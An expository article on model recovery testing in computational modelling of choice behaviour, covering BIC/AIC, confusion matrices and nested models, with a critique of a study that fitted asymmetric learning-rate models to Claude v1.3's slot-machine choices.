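# Simulation-based model recovery for comparing explanations of language model behaviour

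## How a model recovery test works

Model recovery is a simulation test from mathematical psychology. It checks whether a method for choosing between rival explanations of behaviour would pick the right one if it were among those compared. Researchers write each explanation as a candidate model, a mathematical rule with a few adjustable numbers (free parameters) that assigns a probability to each choice a subject could make. They simulate choices from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to those choices, and count how often the method picks the candidate that produced the data (the generating model).

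Psychologists devised the model recovery test to compare explanations of how people and animals make choices, and researchers have since begun to explain the choices of language models in the same way. A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Suppose one plays two slot machines a few hundred times and ends up mostly on the one that pays more often. It may track how well each machine has paid, or it may tend to repeat its earlier choices and have landed on the better machine through a lucky start. A researcher can turn both accounts into formulas, fit both to the transcript and publish the one that fits better. This works only if the account that fits better is the true one, which the researcher can check by trying the method on data whose origin is already known.

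### Why the best fit does not settle the matter

Pitt and Myung (2002), in *When a good fit can be bad*, grant that picking the candidate closest to the data would be reasonable if measurements contained no error. But behavioural data contain a good deal of error, and a flexible candidate fits the error as well as the underlying pattern, so it can fit closely even if it is wrong. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made, which fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices.

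Flexibility is only part of the problem, as research on forgetting shows. Psychologists have long argued about which curve describes how memory fades over time. In 1996 Rubin and Wenzel fitted 105 two-parameter curves to 210 data sets from across the twentieth century and found no clear best fit. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, compared four curves using 77 data sets. On 72 of those data sets, three of the curves had average log-likelihoods of −31, −36 and −38 (a measure of fit, explained below, on which higher is better). The best-fitting curve had five free parameters and the third-best had two, so even the small gap between them was weak evidence for the first. Only the plain exponential curve, at −60, fitted clearly worse.

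Navarro and colleagues attribute the deadlock partly to noise and partly to experiments that could not have settled the question. With three or four delays between study and test, any reasonable curve passes close to all the points. They also point to the similarity of the surviving theories, which have all had to account for the same growing set of findings. Adjusting one theory's parameters can then let it reproduce another's data pattern, which psychologists call mimicry.

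Model recovery matters most where behaviour is nearly the only evidence. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, describe candidate agents as hypotheses about cognition, which researchers can observe only indirectly, through what participants do. Much the same is true of language models. Many companies let outsiders only send text and read the reply, and even when a developer publishes the internal weights, nobody can simply read a learning rule off billions of numbers. Unlike psychologists, researchers studying language models can collect as many choices as they can pay for. This reduces noise but doesn't help separate two explanations that predict the same choices in the experiment.

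### Likelihood and the price of a parameter

The likelihood of a data set is the probability that a candidate model, with its parameters set to particular values, assigns to the choices the subject really made. If a candidate gave three successive choices the probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the likelihood is their product, 0.432. With long data sets the product becomes absurdly small (for 1,000 coin flips it is about 10⁻³⁰¹, near the limit of what a computer's ordinary arithmetic can hold), so researchers add up logarithms instead:

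LL = Σₜ ln p(choice at trial t | everything before trial t, parameter values)

For the three choices above, LL is −0.84. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the parameter values that make LL as high as possible. The search usually climbs from a starting point to the nearest peak, which need not be the highest one. The remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. Wilson and Collins know of no fixed rule for how many starts are enough. They suggest plotting the best value so far against the number of starts and stopping when the curve flattens, and they note that complicated candidates need more starts. In a recovery test, a search with too few starts puts the candidates with the most parameters at a disadvantage, which then looks like a property of the candidates rather than a result of the search.

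Since extra parameters almost always raise the maximum of LL, a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and Akaike's information criterion (AIC) do this with different prices:

BIC = k ln N − 2 LL

AIC = 2k − 2 LL

Here k is the number of free parameters, N is the number of choices, and LL is the maximum log-likelihood found by fitting. Under both criteria, the best model is the one with the lowest score. With 1,000 choices, ln N is 6.9, so an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises LL by more than about 3.5. To lower the AIC, it has to raise LL by more than 1, whatever the size of the data set.

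BIC's penalty for extra parameters has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian would compare candidates by the probability each gives the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allows. Every added parameter spreads that average over a larger space, which lowers it for a candidate that predicts the data well only in a small part of the space. The average is usually too hard to compute, so BIC is used to approximate it: −BIC/2 is approximately its logarithm.

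Cross-validation does not need a formula for penalising complexity. The researcher fits each candidate to part of the data and scores it on the rest, where a candidate that has only fitted noise does badly. This requires enough data to split. Cross-validation is also harder to use when each choice depends on earlier ones, as in any learning task, because the held-out choices are then not independent of the ones used for fitting.

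Wilson and Collins take no position on which criterion is best, and use BIC because it is simple. This is defensible because a recovery test shows how a criterion performs on the candidate models and task being studied, even if its general merits are unsettled.

### The two papers of 2004

Two papers published in 2004 developed the idea of judging candidates on each other's artificial data. *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, by Wagenmakers, Ratcliff, Gomez and Iverson, appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. Its method generates synthetic data from each of two candidates, fits both candidates to every synthetic data set, and records the difference in goodness of fit. According to the documentation of *pbcm*, a software package that implements the method, the result is two distributions of that difference, one for each generating model. A researcher can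 then ask which distribution the difference in the real data more plausibly came from. If the distributions overlap almost completely, even a seemingly large difference in the real data doesn't help the researcher choose between the candidates.

The method has two forms. In the data-informed form, the simulations use parameter values estimated from the real data, and in the data-uninformed form, they use values drawn from a broader distribution set beforehand. The original procedure compares two candidates at a time. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) extended it to larger sets.

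Navarro, Pitt and Myung called their version of the test landscaping. They generated many data sets (a thousand, say) from candidate A, fitted A and B to each, and plotted B's log-likelihood against A's, with one dot per data set. Dots above the diagonal are data sets that B fits better even though A generated them. Drawing the simulation parameters evenly from their ranges would make the landscape depend on how the equation is written. For example, the forgetting curve y = a·exp(−bt) can be rewritten with other parameters and remain the same curve, but drawing a and b evenly is not the same as drawing the new parameters evenly. They therefore used a distribution due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives the same landscape however the equation is written.

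Both methods keep the margin by which one candidate beats another, whereas the table that later became standard records only wins and losses. The margin matters because a flexible candidate can fit better even when the simpler one is true. If the flexible candidate typically wins by five log units on data simulated from the simpler one, then a lead of five in the real data is no evidence for it.

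### The procedure step by step

The version that most researchers now run goes as follows.

1. Choose the candidate models. They should cover the hypotheses in dispute and the dull alternatives too, such as a subject who ignores the task. Wilson and Collins insist that rivals have a genuine chance of describing the behaviour.
2. Fix the task exactly as the real subject meets it, with the same number of choices and the same payoffs.
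3. Set a range for each free parameter and draw values from it at random.
4. Simulate. The candidate gives a probability for each option, the computer draws a choice with those probabilities, the task returns an outcome, and the candidate updates before the next choice. This runs to the last trial.
5. Fit every candidate to the resulting data, the generating model included, from several starting points. The fitting program gets the choices and outcomes and never the true parameter values.
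6. Select the winner by the same criterion that the real analysis will use.
7. Repeat many times with fresh parameter values, for each candidate in turn as the generating model, and tabulate the winners.

The table is the confusion matrix. Here, each row is a generating model and each column is a candidate model. Each cell gives the share of data sets generated by the row's model that the column's model fitted best. With perfect recovery, every diagonal cell is 1 and all others are 0.

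Steps 4 and 5 share most of their code. Ostwald and colleagues build their analyses around a single routine that can present the task to a participant, generate artificial choices, or compute the probability of choices already made. Sharing code is useful because programming errors are a common cause of a bad confusion matrix. Other causes are an experiment with too few trials or the wrong payoffs, and a criterion that penalises parameters too heavily or too lightly. The matrix alone does not identify which of these is responsible.

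### Two slot machines and five explanations

Wilson and Collins demonstrate the test on a two-armed bandit, the standard laboratory name for a choice between two slot machines. One machine pays out with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The player does not know this and makes 1,000 choices. Five candidate models compete:

| No. | Candidate model | Rule for the next choice | Free parameters | First simulation range |
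|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random responding | Pick machine 1 with fixed probability b | b | b uniform on 0–1 |
| 2 | Noisy win-stay-lose-shift | Repeat after a reward and switch after none, except for a share ε of random choices | ε | ε uniform on 0–1 |
| 3 | Rescorla–Wagner | Learn a value for each machine from its payouts, favour the higher | α, β | α uniform on 0–1; β exponential, mean 1 |
| 4 | Choice kernel | Track how often each machine was chosen lately, favour the more frequent | α_c, β_c | as for Rescorla–Wagner |
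| 5 | Rescorla–Wagner plus choice kernel | Add the two influences together | α, β, α_c, β_c | as for its two parts |

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, moves the value Q of the chosen machine part of the way towards the latest reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns values into choice probabilities:

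p(machine k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the better-valued machine gets chosen. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows it approaches certainty. With α = 0.1 and β = 5, say, and both values at zero, a first reward from machine 2 lifts its value to 0.1 and the probability of choosing it next from 50% to 62%. A second reward lifts these to 0.19 and 72%. (The inverse temperature belongs to the candidate model. A language model's own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, is a different thing, though lowering it would tend to push a fitted β up.)

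The choice kernel uses the same two formulas, but it tracks whether the player chose a machine instead of whether the machine paid. It therefore repeats past choices regardless of reward.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 choices from each of the five candidates, using parameters drawn from the ranges in the table, then fitted all five candidates to those choices and selected one by BIC. They did this 100 times per candidate, for a total of 500 data sets and 2,500 fits. BIC selected the correct candidate for every data set generated by random responding, but for only 30% of those generated by the combined candidate. The three candidates with inverse temperatures were generally hard to tell apart.

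They then added 1 to every inverse temperature, keeping the candidates, the task, the number of trials and the criterion the same. The confusion matrix became much more diagonal.

When β is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, 63% of draws fall below 1. A Rescorla–Wagner player whose learned values have settled near the true 0.2 and 0.8 picks the better machine 51.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 57% at β = 0.5. A slightly biased coin would produce nearly the same record with one parameter instead of two. Adding 1 to each β raises the rates to about 66% and 71%. The player's choices also shift with wins and losses during learning, so the coin no longer fits them as well.

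The combined candidate has two more parameters than Rescorla–Wagner alone, so its log-likelihood must be more than 6.9 higher for it to have the better BIC. The improvement is too small if the habit component is weak in a given simulation, and the combined candidate loses to the choice kernel for the same reason if the value component is weak. When two values are drawn independently from the first range, at least one is below 0.5 in 63% of cases.

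### Reading the table in reverse

A confusion matrix starts from a known generating model and gives the chance of each verdict. Someone with real data has the verdict and wants to know the generating model. Wilson and Collins call the table for that second question the inversion matrix, and it follows from the first by Bayes' rule:

p(generated by X | Y fits best) = p(Y fits best | generated by X) · p(X) / Σ_Z p(Y fits best | generated by Z) · p(Z)

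Here p(X) is the probability of X before seeing any data, and the sum runs over all candidates Z. If all candidates have the same prior probability, the priors cancel, and the formula reduces to dividing each cell of the confusion matrix by its column total.

Counterintuitively, a candidate that is recovered more often can be less likely to have generated the data when it wins. In the noisier of the two simulations, random responding won whenever it generated the data, but the probability that it generated the data when it wins is only 54%. That probability is 97% for the combined candidate, which was recovered only 30% of the time.

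Counting data sets resolves the apparent paradox. BIC selected random responding for all 100 of the data sets it generated. Those 100 were 54% of its total wins, so it must have won about 185 data sets, including about 85 of the 400 that other candidates generated. Those 85 came from noisy players whose choices looked random. The combined candidate won 30 of its own data sets, and 97% corresponds to 30 out of 31, so it won only one of the other 400 by mistake. BIC penalises this candidate heavily for its four parameters, so it seldom wins and is hardly ever selected wrongly.

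A high diagonal value alone is not a reason to believe a verdict, because a candidate that wins on nearly every simulated dataset will also have one. The rest of the candidate's column is needed to interpret a win, since it shows how often the candidate wins on data generated by other candidates. Papers that report only the diagonal omit this information.

The results can also change if the candidates' prior probabilities are unequal. Suppose earlier work makes it very likely that the subject responds to rewards, so random responding starts at 5% and the other four candidates share the remaining 95% equally. If random responding then wins, its probability rises to about 20%. A win for the combined candidate still gives it a probability of 97%, because its one false win must have come from a candidate with the same prior probability.

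Each cell is also an estimate from a limited number of simulations. If the true rate is p and there are n data sets in the row, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 0.30 from 100 data sets that is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.046, which puts the true rate roughly between 0.21 and 0.39. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. A cell of 1.00 from 100 data sets gives an error of zero, though a true rate of 0.97 could produce the same result. Errors in these cells carry over to the inversion matrix and can become larger there. For example, if the combined candidate had won on one more data set simulated from another candidate, its 97% would have fallen to 94%.

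### Where the simulated parameters come from

If adding 1 to a parameter can turn a bad confusion matrix into a good one, a researcher can get a good matrix by choosing convenient parameter values. Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of simulated parameter values to those found by fitting the real data or, if no data exist yet, to the range in earlier studies.

Studies differ in how they choose parameters for the simulated participants. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* (2025) created 200 virtual participants per candidate with parameters drawn from a broad range, for instance uniformly over all possible values. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) simulated 12 candidates with parameters estimated from its participants' behaviour, and reported strong recovery of nearly all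 12, including the two that had performed best on the real data. Drawing from a broad range tests the experiment in general. Using estimated parameters tests the published conclusion more directly, because results averaged over a broad range can include parameter values that make the candidates easy to tell apart but that no actual subject has.

Researchers can also run the test separately for each subject. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* (2026) examines whether people's judgements of time follow duration or its logarithm. For each of 45 combinations of observer and condition, the researchers used the fitted parameters of both candidate models to generate 2,000 simulated data sets, with the same number and placement of trials as the observer had received. They decided in advance that the linear model should win at most 5% of the data sets generated by the logarithmic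 model and at least 95% of its own. If the test fails for an observer, the experiment was poorly suited to identifying the generating model for someone with those parameter values, however clearly the observer's real data seemed to favour one model.

Noise also spreads the errors unevenly. *Model recovery analysis in the noise-amplitude grid space* found a perfect confusion matrix in simulations with a strong signal. As the signal weakened, the matrix increasingly showed systematic errors, with data from one candidate regularly attributed to the same wrong competitor. In the bandit example, that competitor is random responding. When the same explanation wins for many noisy subjects, the subjects may be behaving consistently, or the comparison may be making the same error each time. A recovery test at realistic noise levels is the way to tell which.

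### When one candidate contains another

Two candidates are nested when fixing some parameters of one gives the other. For example, Rescorla–Wagner is the combined candidate with β_c fixed at zero. Recovery tends to be worst for nested candidates, but they are common because the natural way to test for a mechanism is to compare a formula that includes it with one that doesn't.

*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from human data. In the two-step task, a first choice leads to one of two further choices, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the second choice is rewarded with a probability that drifts over time. The candidate models are based on active inference, a theory in which an agent selects actions both to get preferred outcomes and to learn about its surroundings. The paper combines active inference with a drift-diffusion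 process, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice and the response time.

The full candidate has eleven free parameters. Three of them govern how beliefs change: one makes beliefs about chosen actions decay, one does the same for unchosen actions, and one gives surprising outcomes more weight. Setting any one of these three to zero gives a special case, so there are four variants including the full model. The fifth candidate is a reinforcement-learning model, also combined with a drift-diffusion process. The researchers ran 23 simulations per candidate, one for each participant in their sample, and started every fit from 35 random points.

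The selection procedure recovered the rival perfectly, but it often attributed the full active-inference candidate's data to the special case without decay for chosen actions or the one without surprise. It did modestly better on the remaining variants. The confusion with the special case without surprise is expected, because when the surprise parameter drawn for the full candidate happens to be small, the two models produce nearly the same data, and the special case carries a smaller complexity penalty.

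In theory, BIC will more often choose a special case and miss a mechanism that is present, because it penalises extra parameters more heavily, while AIC will more often include a mechanism that is absent. When the extra parameter is unnecessary and can be positive or negative, AIC selects the larger candidate in about 16% of large samples, while BIC with 1,000 choices does so in under 1%. (Both rates halve when the parameter cannot go below zero, as with a decay rate.) In the simulations of Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, the two criteria gave similar confusion matrices overall, though AIC recovered the full candidate and the variant without decay for unchosen actions somewhat better. With 23 data sets per row, a cell near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10, so a slight advantage reflects only a few data sets.

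BIC and AIC gave different results for the real participants. Under BIC, the variant without decay for chosen actions best described an estimated 44% of people, and the variant without surprise best described 35%. Under AIC, the full model best described 70%. The researchers chose the full model because the recovery analysis had shown how often it is mistaken for the other two, and they repeated their later analyses with those two variants in an appendix.

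They are right that a BIC win for a special case cannot rule out the full candidate, because BIC so often selects a special case when the full candidate generated the data. But this does not make the full candidate more likely to be correct, since the special cases would also win on their own data. Favouring the full candidate requires its column of the AIC matrix, which shows how often it wins on data it did not generate. The broader finding is better supported, because active inference as a family beat the reinforcement-learning rival under both criteria, and that rival is the one candidate that could always be identified in the simulations.

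Some researchers think the test measures the wrong thing. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* (2026) likens a recovery analysis to a power calculation, which is useful before an experiment but of limited use afterwards, when researchers need to know how strongly the data they have favour one candidate. The paper also objects to the idea of a true candidate. A simple process and any number of needlessly complicated ones can produce the same data. A good method will then choose the simple one, even if a complicated one generated the data, and the confusion matrix will count that choice as an error.

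This objection is strong for nested candidates. A full candidate with a surprise parameter of 0.001 is practically the same as the special case, so choosing the simpler candidate is a mistake only in a technical sense. But the objection does not apply to confusions between candidates of equal size, or to failures of the search for the best parameters. Anyone who wants to report that surprise plays no part in a subject's learning also has to know how often the method would miss a real surprise term of moderate size. Simulation is still needed when the data are already in hand, because BIC only approximates the strength of evidence and the approximation has to be checked.

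### Two neighbouring tests

Researchers often report model recovery alongside parameter recovery, and the two are easy to confuse. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates data from one candidate with known parameter values, fits the same candidate to the data, and checks whether the fitted values match the known ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the Rescorla–Wagner candidate on the bandit task. The fitted inverse temperatures matched the simulated ones well between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range. At very high inverse temperatures, the player almost always chooses the machine it values more, so further increases barely change its choices.

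A study can do well on parameter recovery but poorly on model recovery. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues hoped that adding response times would help to tell their candidate models apart. This largely failed, but it greatly improved parameter recovery. In the full candidate, the correlation between true and recovered values rose from 0.41 to 0.89 for the learning rate and from 0.53 to 0.97 for the parameter that governs habit. Their method could thus estimate how fast a simulated participant learned, given the right candidate, but could not reliably identify which candidate was right.

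For the posterior predictive check, the researcher returns to the real data, simulates the task using the winning candidate with its fitted parameters, and compares the simulated behaviour with the subject's. The likelihood used in fitting is computed by predicting each choice from the subject's actual history up to that point, so a poor candidate's wrong predictions don't carry over into later trials. In a free-running simulation they can, because each choice depends on the candidate's own earlier choices.

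Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which neither candidate model generated the data, a situation statisticians call misspecification. The data came from a reinforcement-learning agent in a task where the good and bad options swap partway through. The candidates were a choice kernel and win-stay-lose-shift. The choice kernel fitted better by every measure of model comparison because the agent tended to repeat its choices. When simulated on the task, however, the choice kernel could not follow the reversal, since rewards have no effect on it. Win-stay-lose-shift could, despite its worse fit. A recovery test on these two candidates might have produced a perfect diagonal and would not have revealed the misspecification, because every data set in such a test is simulated from one of the candidates.

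## Do language models learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones?

In laboratory gambling tasks, people often seem to learn more from wins than from losses. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model, by fitting two versions of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices. The model's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned came from the earlier plays listed in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

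### Fifty runs through four casinos

The researchers told Claude that it would visit four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, labelled with random letters, which paid either 50 cents or nothing. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, and in another both paid out 75% of the time. In each of the other two, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. Before each choice, the researchers gave Claude a list of all the payouts so far and the name of the current casino, and asked it to choose a machine. They ran the task 50 times, with 96 choices per run, at a sampling temperature of zero. They took the design from Lefebvre and colleagues' 2017 experiment with people.

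One candidate model was the ordinary Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a single learning rate. The other had separate learning rates for positive and negative surprises:

δ = r − Q

Q ← Q + α⁺δ if δ > 0

Q ← Q + α⁻δ if δ < 0

Here r is the payout, Q is the current value of the chosen machine, and δ is the surprise, or prediction error. Both candidates turn values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, which adds one free parameter, so the ordinary rule has two free parameters and the version with separate learning rates has three. The two are nested, since setting α⁺ = α⁻ gives the ordinary rule.

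The candidate with two learning rates was the most probable, with a mean posterior probability of 0.93. Its rates averaged 0.87 for positive surprises and 0.10 for negative ones. If those numbers describe how Claude learned, a win moved its estimate of a machine's value almost all the way to the payout, and a loss then lowered that estimate by only a tenth. People in the original experiment showed a milder form of the same bias.

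### What a second learning rate has to earn

With 96 choices, the BIC penalty for the second learning rate is ln 96, or about 4.56. To lower the BIC, the second rate must raise the log-likelihood by more than half that, about 2.28, which means making the whole sequence of choices about ten times as probable.

Schubert and colleagues turned each run's BIC scores into posterior probabilities, giving the candidates equal prior probability:

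p(candidate m | choices) ≈ exp(−BICₘ/2) / Σᵢ exp(−BICᵢ/2)

If the second learning rate did not improve the fit in a run, the larger candidate would still have a probability of about 0.09. For that probability to reach 0.93, the second rate must improve the fit by about 4.9 log units, more than twice the penalty for adding it. The reported 0.93 is an average, though, and could also come from 46 runs near 1 and four in which the second rate did not help. Either way, the ordinary rule fits clearly worse in most runs.

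A posterior probability only compares the candidates with each other, so it doesn't show how well the better one fits. Guessing at random gives 96 choices a log-likelihood of −66.5. If the two candidates scored −50 and −55, the better one would have a posterior probability of 0.94, but it would typically have given Claude's actual choice a probability of only 59%.

The February 2024 preprint and its four appendices contain no model recovery or parameter recovery test. A model recovery test with these two candidates would probably have succeeded, because learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10 produce very different behaviour from any single rate, so the BIC should usually identify the generating model. But every synthetic data set in such a test would come from a learner that repeats choices only because of the rewards they produced.

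### How a habit turns into optimism

The missing rival is a learner with equal rates and a habit of repeating its own choices, whatever they paid. Psychologists call this habit perseveration. The learner is essentially the combined candidate from the bandit example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, write its choice probabilities as

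p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(C_A − C_B)))

Here C is each machine's choice trace, which works like the choice kernel and lies between 0 and 1. The parameter φ sets the strength of the habit. With φ = 1.5, a player who has chosen machine A for a long time and values both machines equally will choose A again about 82% of the time.

A little algebra shows why a fit without φ mistakes this habit for optimism. Suppose both machines in a casino start at 0.25 dollars, the average payout in Claude's task. The player tries one of them, wins 50 cents, plays it again and gets nothing. With a single learning rate α, the machine's value is now

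0.25 × (1 + α)(1 − α) = 0.25 × (1 − α²)

This is below 0.25 for every positive learning rate α, so the ordinary rule always favours the untried machine after a win and a loss. If the player stays with the first machine, the rule can only account for the choice as noise. Separate learning rates for wins and losses can explain why the player stays. With rates of 0.87 for wins and 0.10 for losses, it takes six losses in a row after the first win to bring the value back below 0.25. A player who repeats a choice from habit will therefore look like one who learns little from losses.

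Kentaro Katahira described this artefact in 2018, and Sugawara and Katahira reproduced it. They simulated 100 learners with a habit of φ = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 for both wins and losses, then fitted the candidate with two rates and no habit. The fit gave a higher rate for positive surprises than for negative ones. In the reverse case, they simulated learners with an optimistic bias and no habit, fitted a candidate with a habit and equal rates, and found a habit that did not exist.

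Schubert and colleagues concede that some other process might explain their learning rates, but add that experiments with people had not yet supported any such alternative. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sugawara and Katahira's paper, which had appeared three years earlier and included an experiment with 143 people. In that experiment, the difference between the learning rates disappeared once the fitted model included a habit based on several past choices.

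### Full feedback and forced choices

Schubert and colleagues ran two further experiments, 24 times each, that might seem to be evidence against the habit. Both follow designs that Chambon and colleagues used with people in 2020.

In the first, Claude was also shown what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. The researchers fitted four learning rates, one for each combination of chosen or unchosen machine and positive or negative surprise. Claude again seemed to learn more from positive surprises about the chosen machine, but more from negative surprises about the unchosen one. A smaller candidate with two rates, one for outcomes that confirm the choice and one for outcomes that count against it, did better than the four-rate candidate, with a mean posterior probability of 0.92. This pattern looks like confirmation bias, and a general tendency to learn more from positive surprises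 could not produce it.

A habit can look like a confirmation bias if the fitted model has no habit term. A habitual player tends to stay with a machine after it loses, and also after learning that the other machine would have won. A model without a habit term can fit this behaviour by giving both events low learning rates, and these are the two rates that came out low for Claude. Sugawara and Katahira confirmed that a habit can have this effect by simulating learners with a habit and four learning rates of 0.5. The fit without a habit term still showed a confirmation bias.

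Full feedback does help prevent a simpler kind of repetition. In the first experiment, each play added the chosen machine's letter to the prompt, so a language model that favoured the letter it had seen most often would keep choosing the same machine. With full feedback, both letters appear on every visit, so this preference no longer favours either machine. But the prompt still marks which machine Claude played, so full feedback would not remove a tendency to copy its own earlier plays.

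In the other experiment, half of the blocks mixed Claude's own choices (free trials) with trials in which "someone else" played (forced trials). The forced trials showed each machine equally often. The researchers compared two learning models. One had four learning rates, for positive and negative surprises in free and forced trials. The other kept the two rates for free trials but used a single rate for all forced trials. The comparison favoured the simpler model, with a mean posterior probability of 0.77. In free trials, the learning rates were 0.35 for positive surprises and 0.08 for negative ones. Schubert and colleagues conclude that Claude learns more from positive surprises when it makes the choices itself, but not when it observes someone else's.

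The habit learner also predicts symmetric learning on the forced trials, as long as its habit tracks only its own choices. Another player's win or loss then updates the values at the ordinary rate without changing the habit trace, so there is no excess repetition to show up as an asymmetry in the fit. An asymmetry on these trials would have counted against the habit account, but the experiment did not find one.

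The 0.77 is also weaker support for symmetry than it seems. The researchers fitted these candidates to the 240 free choices in the mixed blocks of each run, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by 2.74. If the parameter did not improve the fit, the smaller candidate would score about 0.94 in every run. A useless parameter usually fits a little noise, which would lower the average to roughly 0.90. An average of 0.77 suggests that separate forced-trial rates helped noticeably in at least some of the 24 runs. A recovery test could have shown how often this comparison misses a moderate forced-trial asymmetry.

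### Adding a habit to the comparison

The natural solution is to fit a hybrid model with both unequal learning rates and a habit, then check whether the rates still differ. Researchers have disagreed for several years about how this changes the results for human data.

Sugawara and Katahira first tested the hybrid model on simulated learners. It recovered unequal learning rates for the learners simulated with them, and estimated nearly equal rates for the habitual learners. They then compared candidate models by their average score across the simulated learners. This identified the generating model in every case except one, where hybrid learners with a confirmation bias received full feedback and no candidate stood out. Even in the successful cases, the average over 100 learners can favour the right model while many individual learners are matched to the wrong one. A confusion matrix would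 count those individual errors.

The results on real data were mixed. In a 2017 data set from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, the optimistic bias disappeared with partial feedback and shrank considerably with full feedback. In a 2012 data set from Niv and colleagues, people had learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and this difference remained almost unchanged. A habit term that covered only the previous choice left much of the apparent bias in place, because the learning rates still had to account for repetition of earlier choices. A language model has its whole history in the prompt, so a fit to its choices would also need a habit term that covers earlier choices.

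Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which pools nine experiments with 363 people. Adding a gradual habit to the model made the estimated bias smaller, but the bias remained significant overall and in most of the experiments.

That reply depends on the hybrid separating the two processes cleanly, but Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (2025) that it often does not. They fitted a model with a habit and equal learning rates to each person's choices in ten experiments, simulated each person 1,001 times with the fitted parameters, and then fitted the hybrid to the simulated choices. The fitted hybrid showed a confirmation bias in nearly all ten experiments, including the three that mixed free and forced choices, even though none of the simulated learners had one. It also underestimated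 their habits.

Part of the false bias comes from the fitting method. Earlier studies had given φ a prior centred on zero, which pulls the estimated habit towards zero and leaves the learning rates to account for the remaining repetition. Maximum likelihood reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one full-feedback task, the bias remained detectable until each learner had made about 7,000 choices with maximum likelihood, or around 100,000 with priors. The reanalysed experiments had between 96 and 720 choices per person, and the two shortest used the same payout probabilities as Claude's four casinos. Adding a habit to the model fitted to each of Claude's 96-choice runs would therefore not have been enough to remove the false bias.

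Pooling data is easier to justify for a language model than for people, who may each have a different learning rate. Fifty runs of Claude all come from one set of weights, so a researcher could reasonably fit one set of parameters to all of them. The original runs give 4,800 choices in total, and 73 runs would give more than 7,000. Those thresholds come from simulated learners with human-like parameters, so a researcher would have to recalculate them for Claude.

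With ordinary amounts of data, Vidal-Perez and colleagues recommend measuring the false bias that simulated habitual learners produce and testing whether the bias in the real data is larger. Their method resembles the data-informed parametric bootstrap from 2004. They still found a significant bias in five of the ten human experiments when they measured it as the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Across all ten experiments together, they still found evidence for a real bias on both measures.

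Habit and unequal learning both seem to be real in people, though the second is smaller than it first appeared. These findings don't establish whether Claude v1.3's gap of 0.77 reflects unequal learning, habit or both. The gap is much larger than the human estimate of about 0.1 that Vidal-Perez and colleagues obtained across experiments, but it comes from fitting a model that leaves out habit. Only a simulation of the casino task could show how strong a habit would have to be to produce a gap that large.

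### An ideal learner that looks optimistic

Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in the same tasks, and found the same three patterns in the fitted learning rates. In the four-casino task, the two-rate candidate had a posterior probability of 0.99. Earlier work had shown that such training produces learners close to the Bayesian ideal, so the researchers suggest that unequal updating may be a rational response to the task.

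But the Bayesian ideal for these machines updates its beliefs symmetrically. In training, the win probabilities came from a uniform distribution. After n plays, an ideal learner's estimate m of a machine's win probability changes with the next result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) as follows:

m ← m + (result − m) / (n + 3)

The ideal learning rate is 1/3 for the first result, 1/4 for the second, and so on, for both wins and losses. If the networks came close to this ideal, their beliefs had no optimistic bias, and the unequal rates must have come from the fitting procedure.

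A falling learning rate could explain why the fitted rates are higher for good outcomes. Vidal-Perez and colleagues note that a falling rate makes choices persist, because an established preference takes many bad results to undo. They suspect that model fitting confuses several processes that have this effect. Neither of Schubert's candidate models lets the rate fall, so both would be misspecified for a network that learned this way. The networks may behave rationally, but fitted rates from a misspecified model cannot establish that rational learners learn more from good outcomes. A recovery test could simulate choices from the ideal learner and record how often the two-rate model fits them better than the ordinary rule.

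### Behaviour that would separate the explanations

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that comparing how well models fit the data can never reject a model outright, but simulating the fitted model can. In their survey of about 300 papers from leading journals, up to 82% of the studies that used computational models ran no such simulation. They also ask that every comparison include one model that can produce the behaviour and one that cannot.

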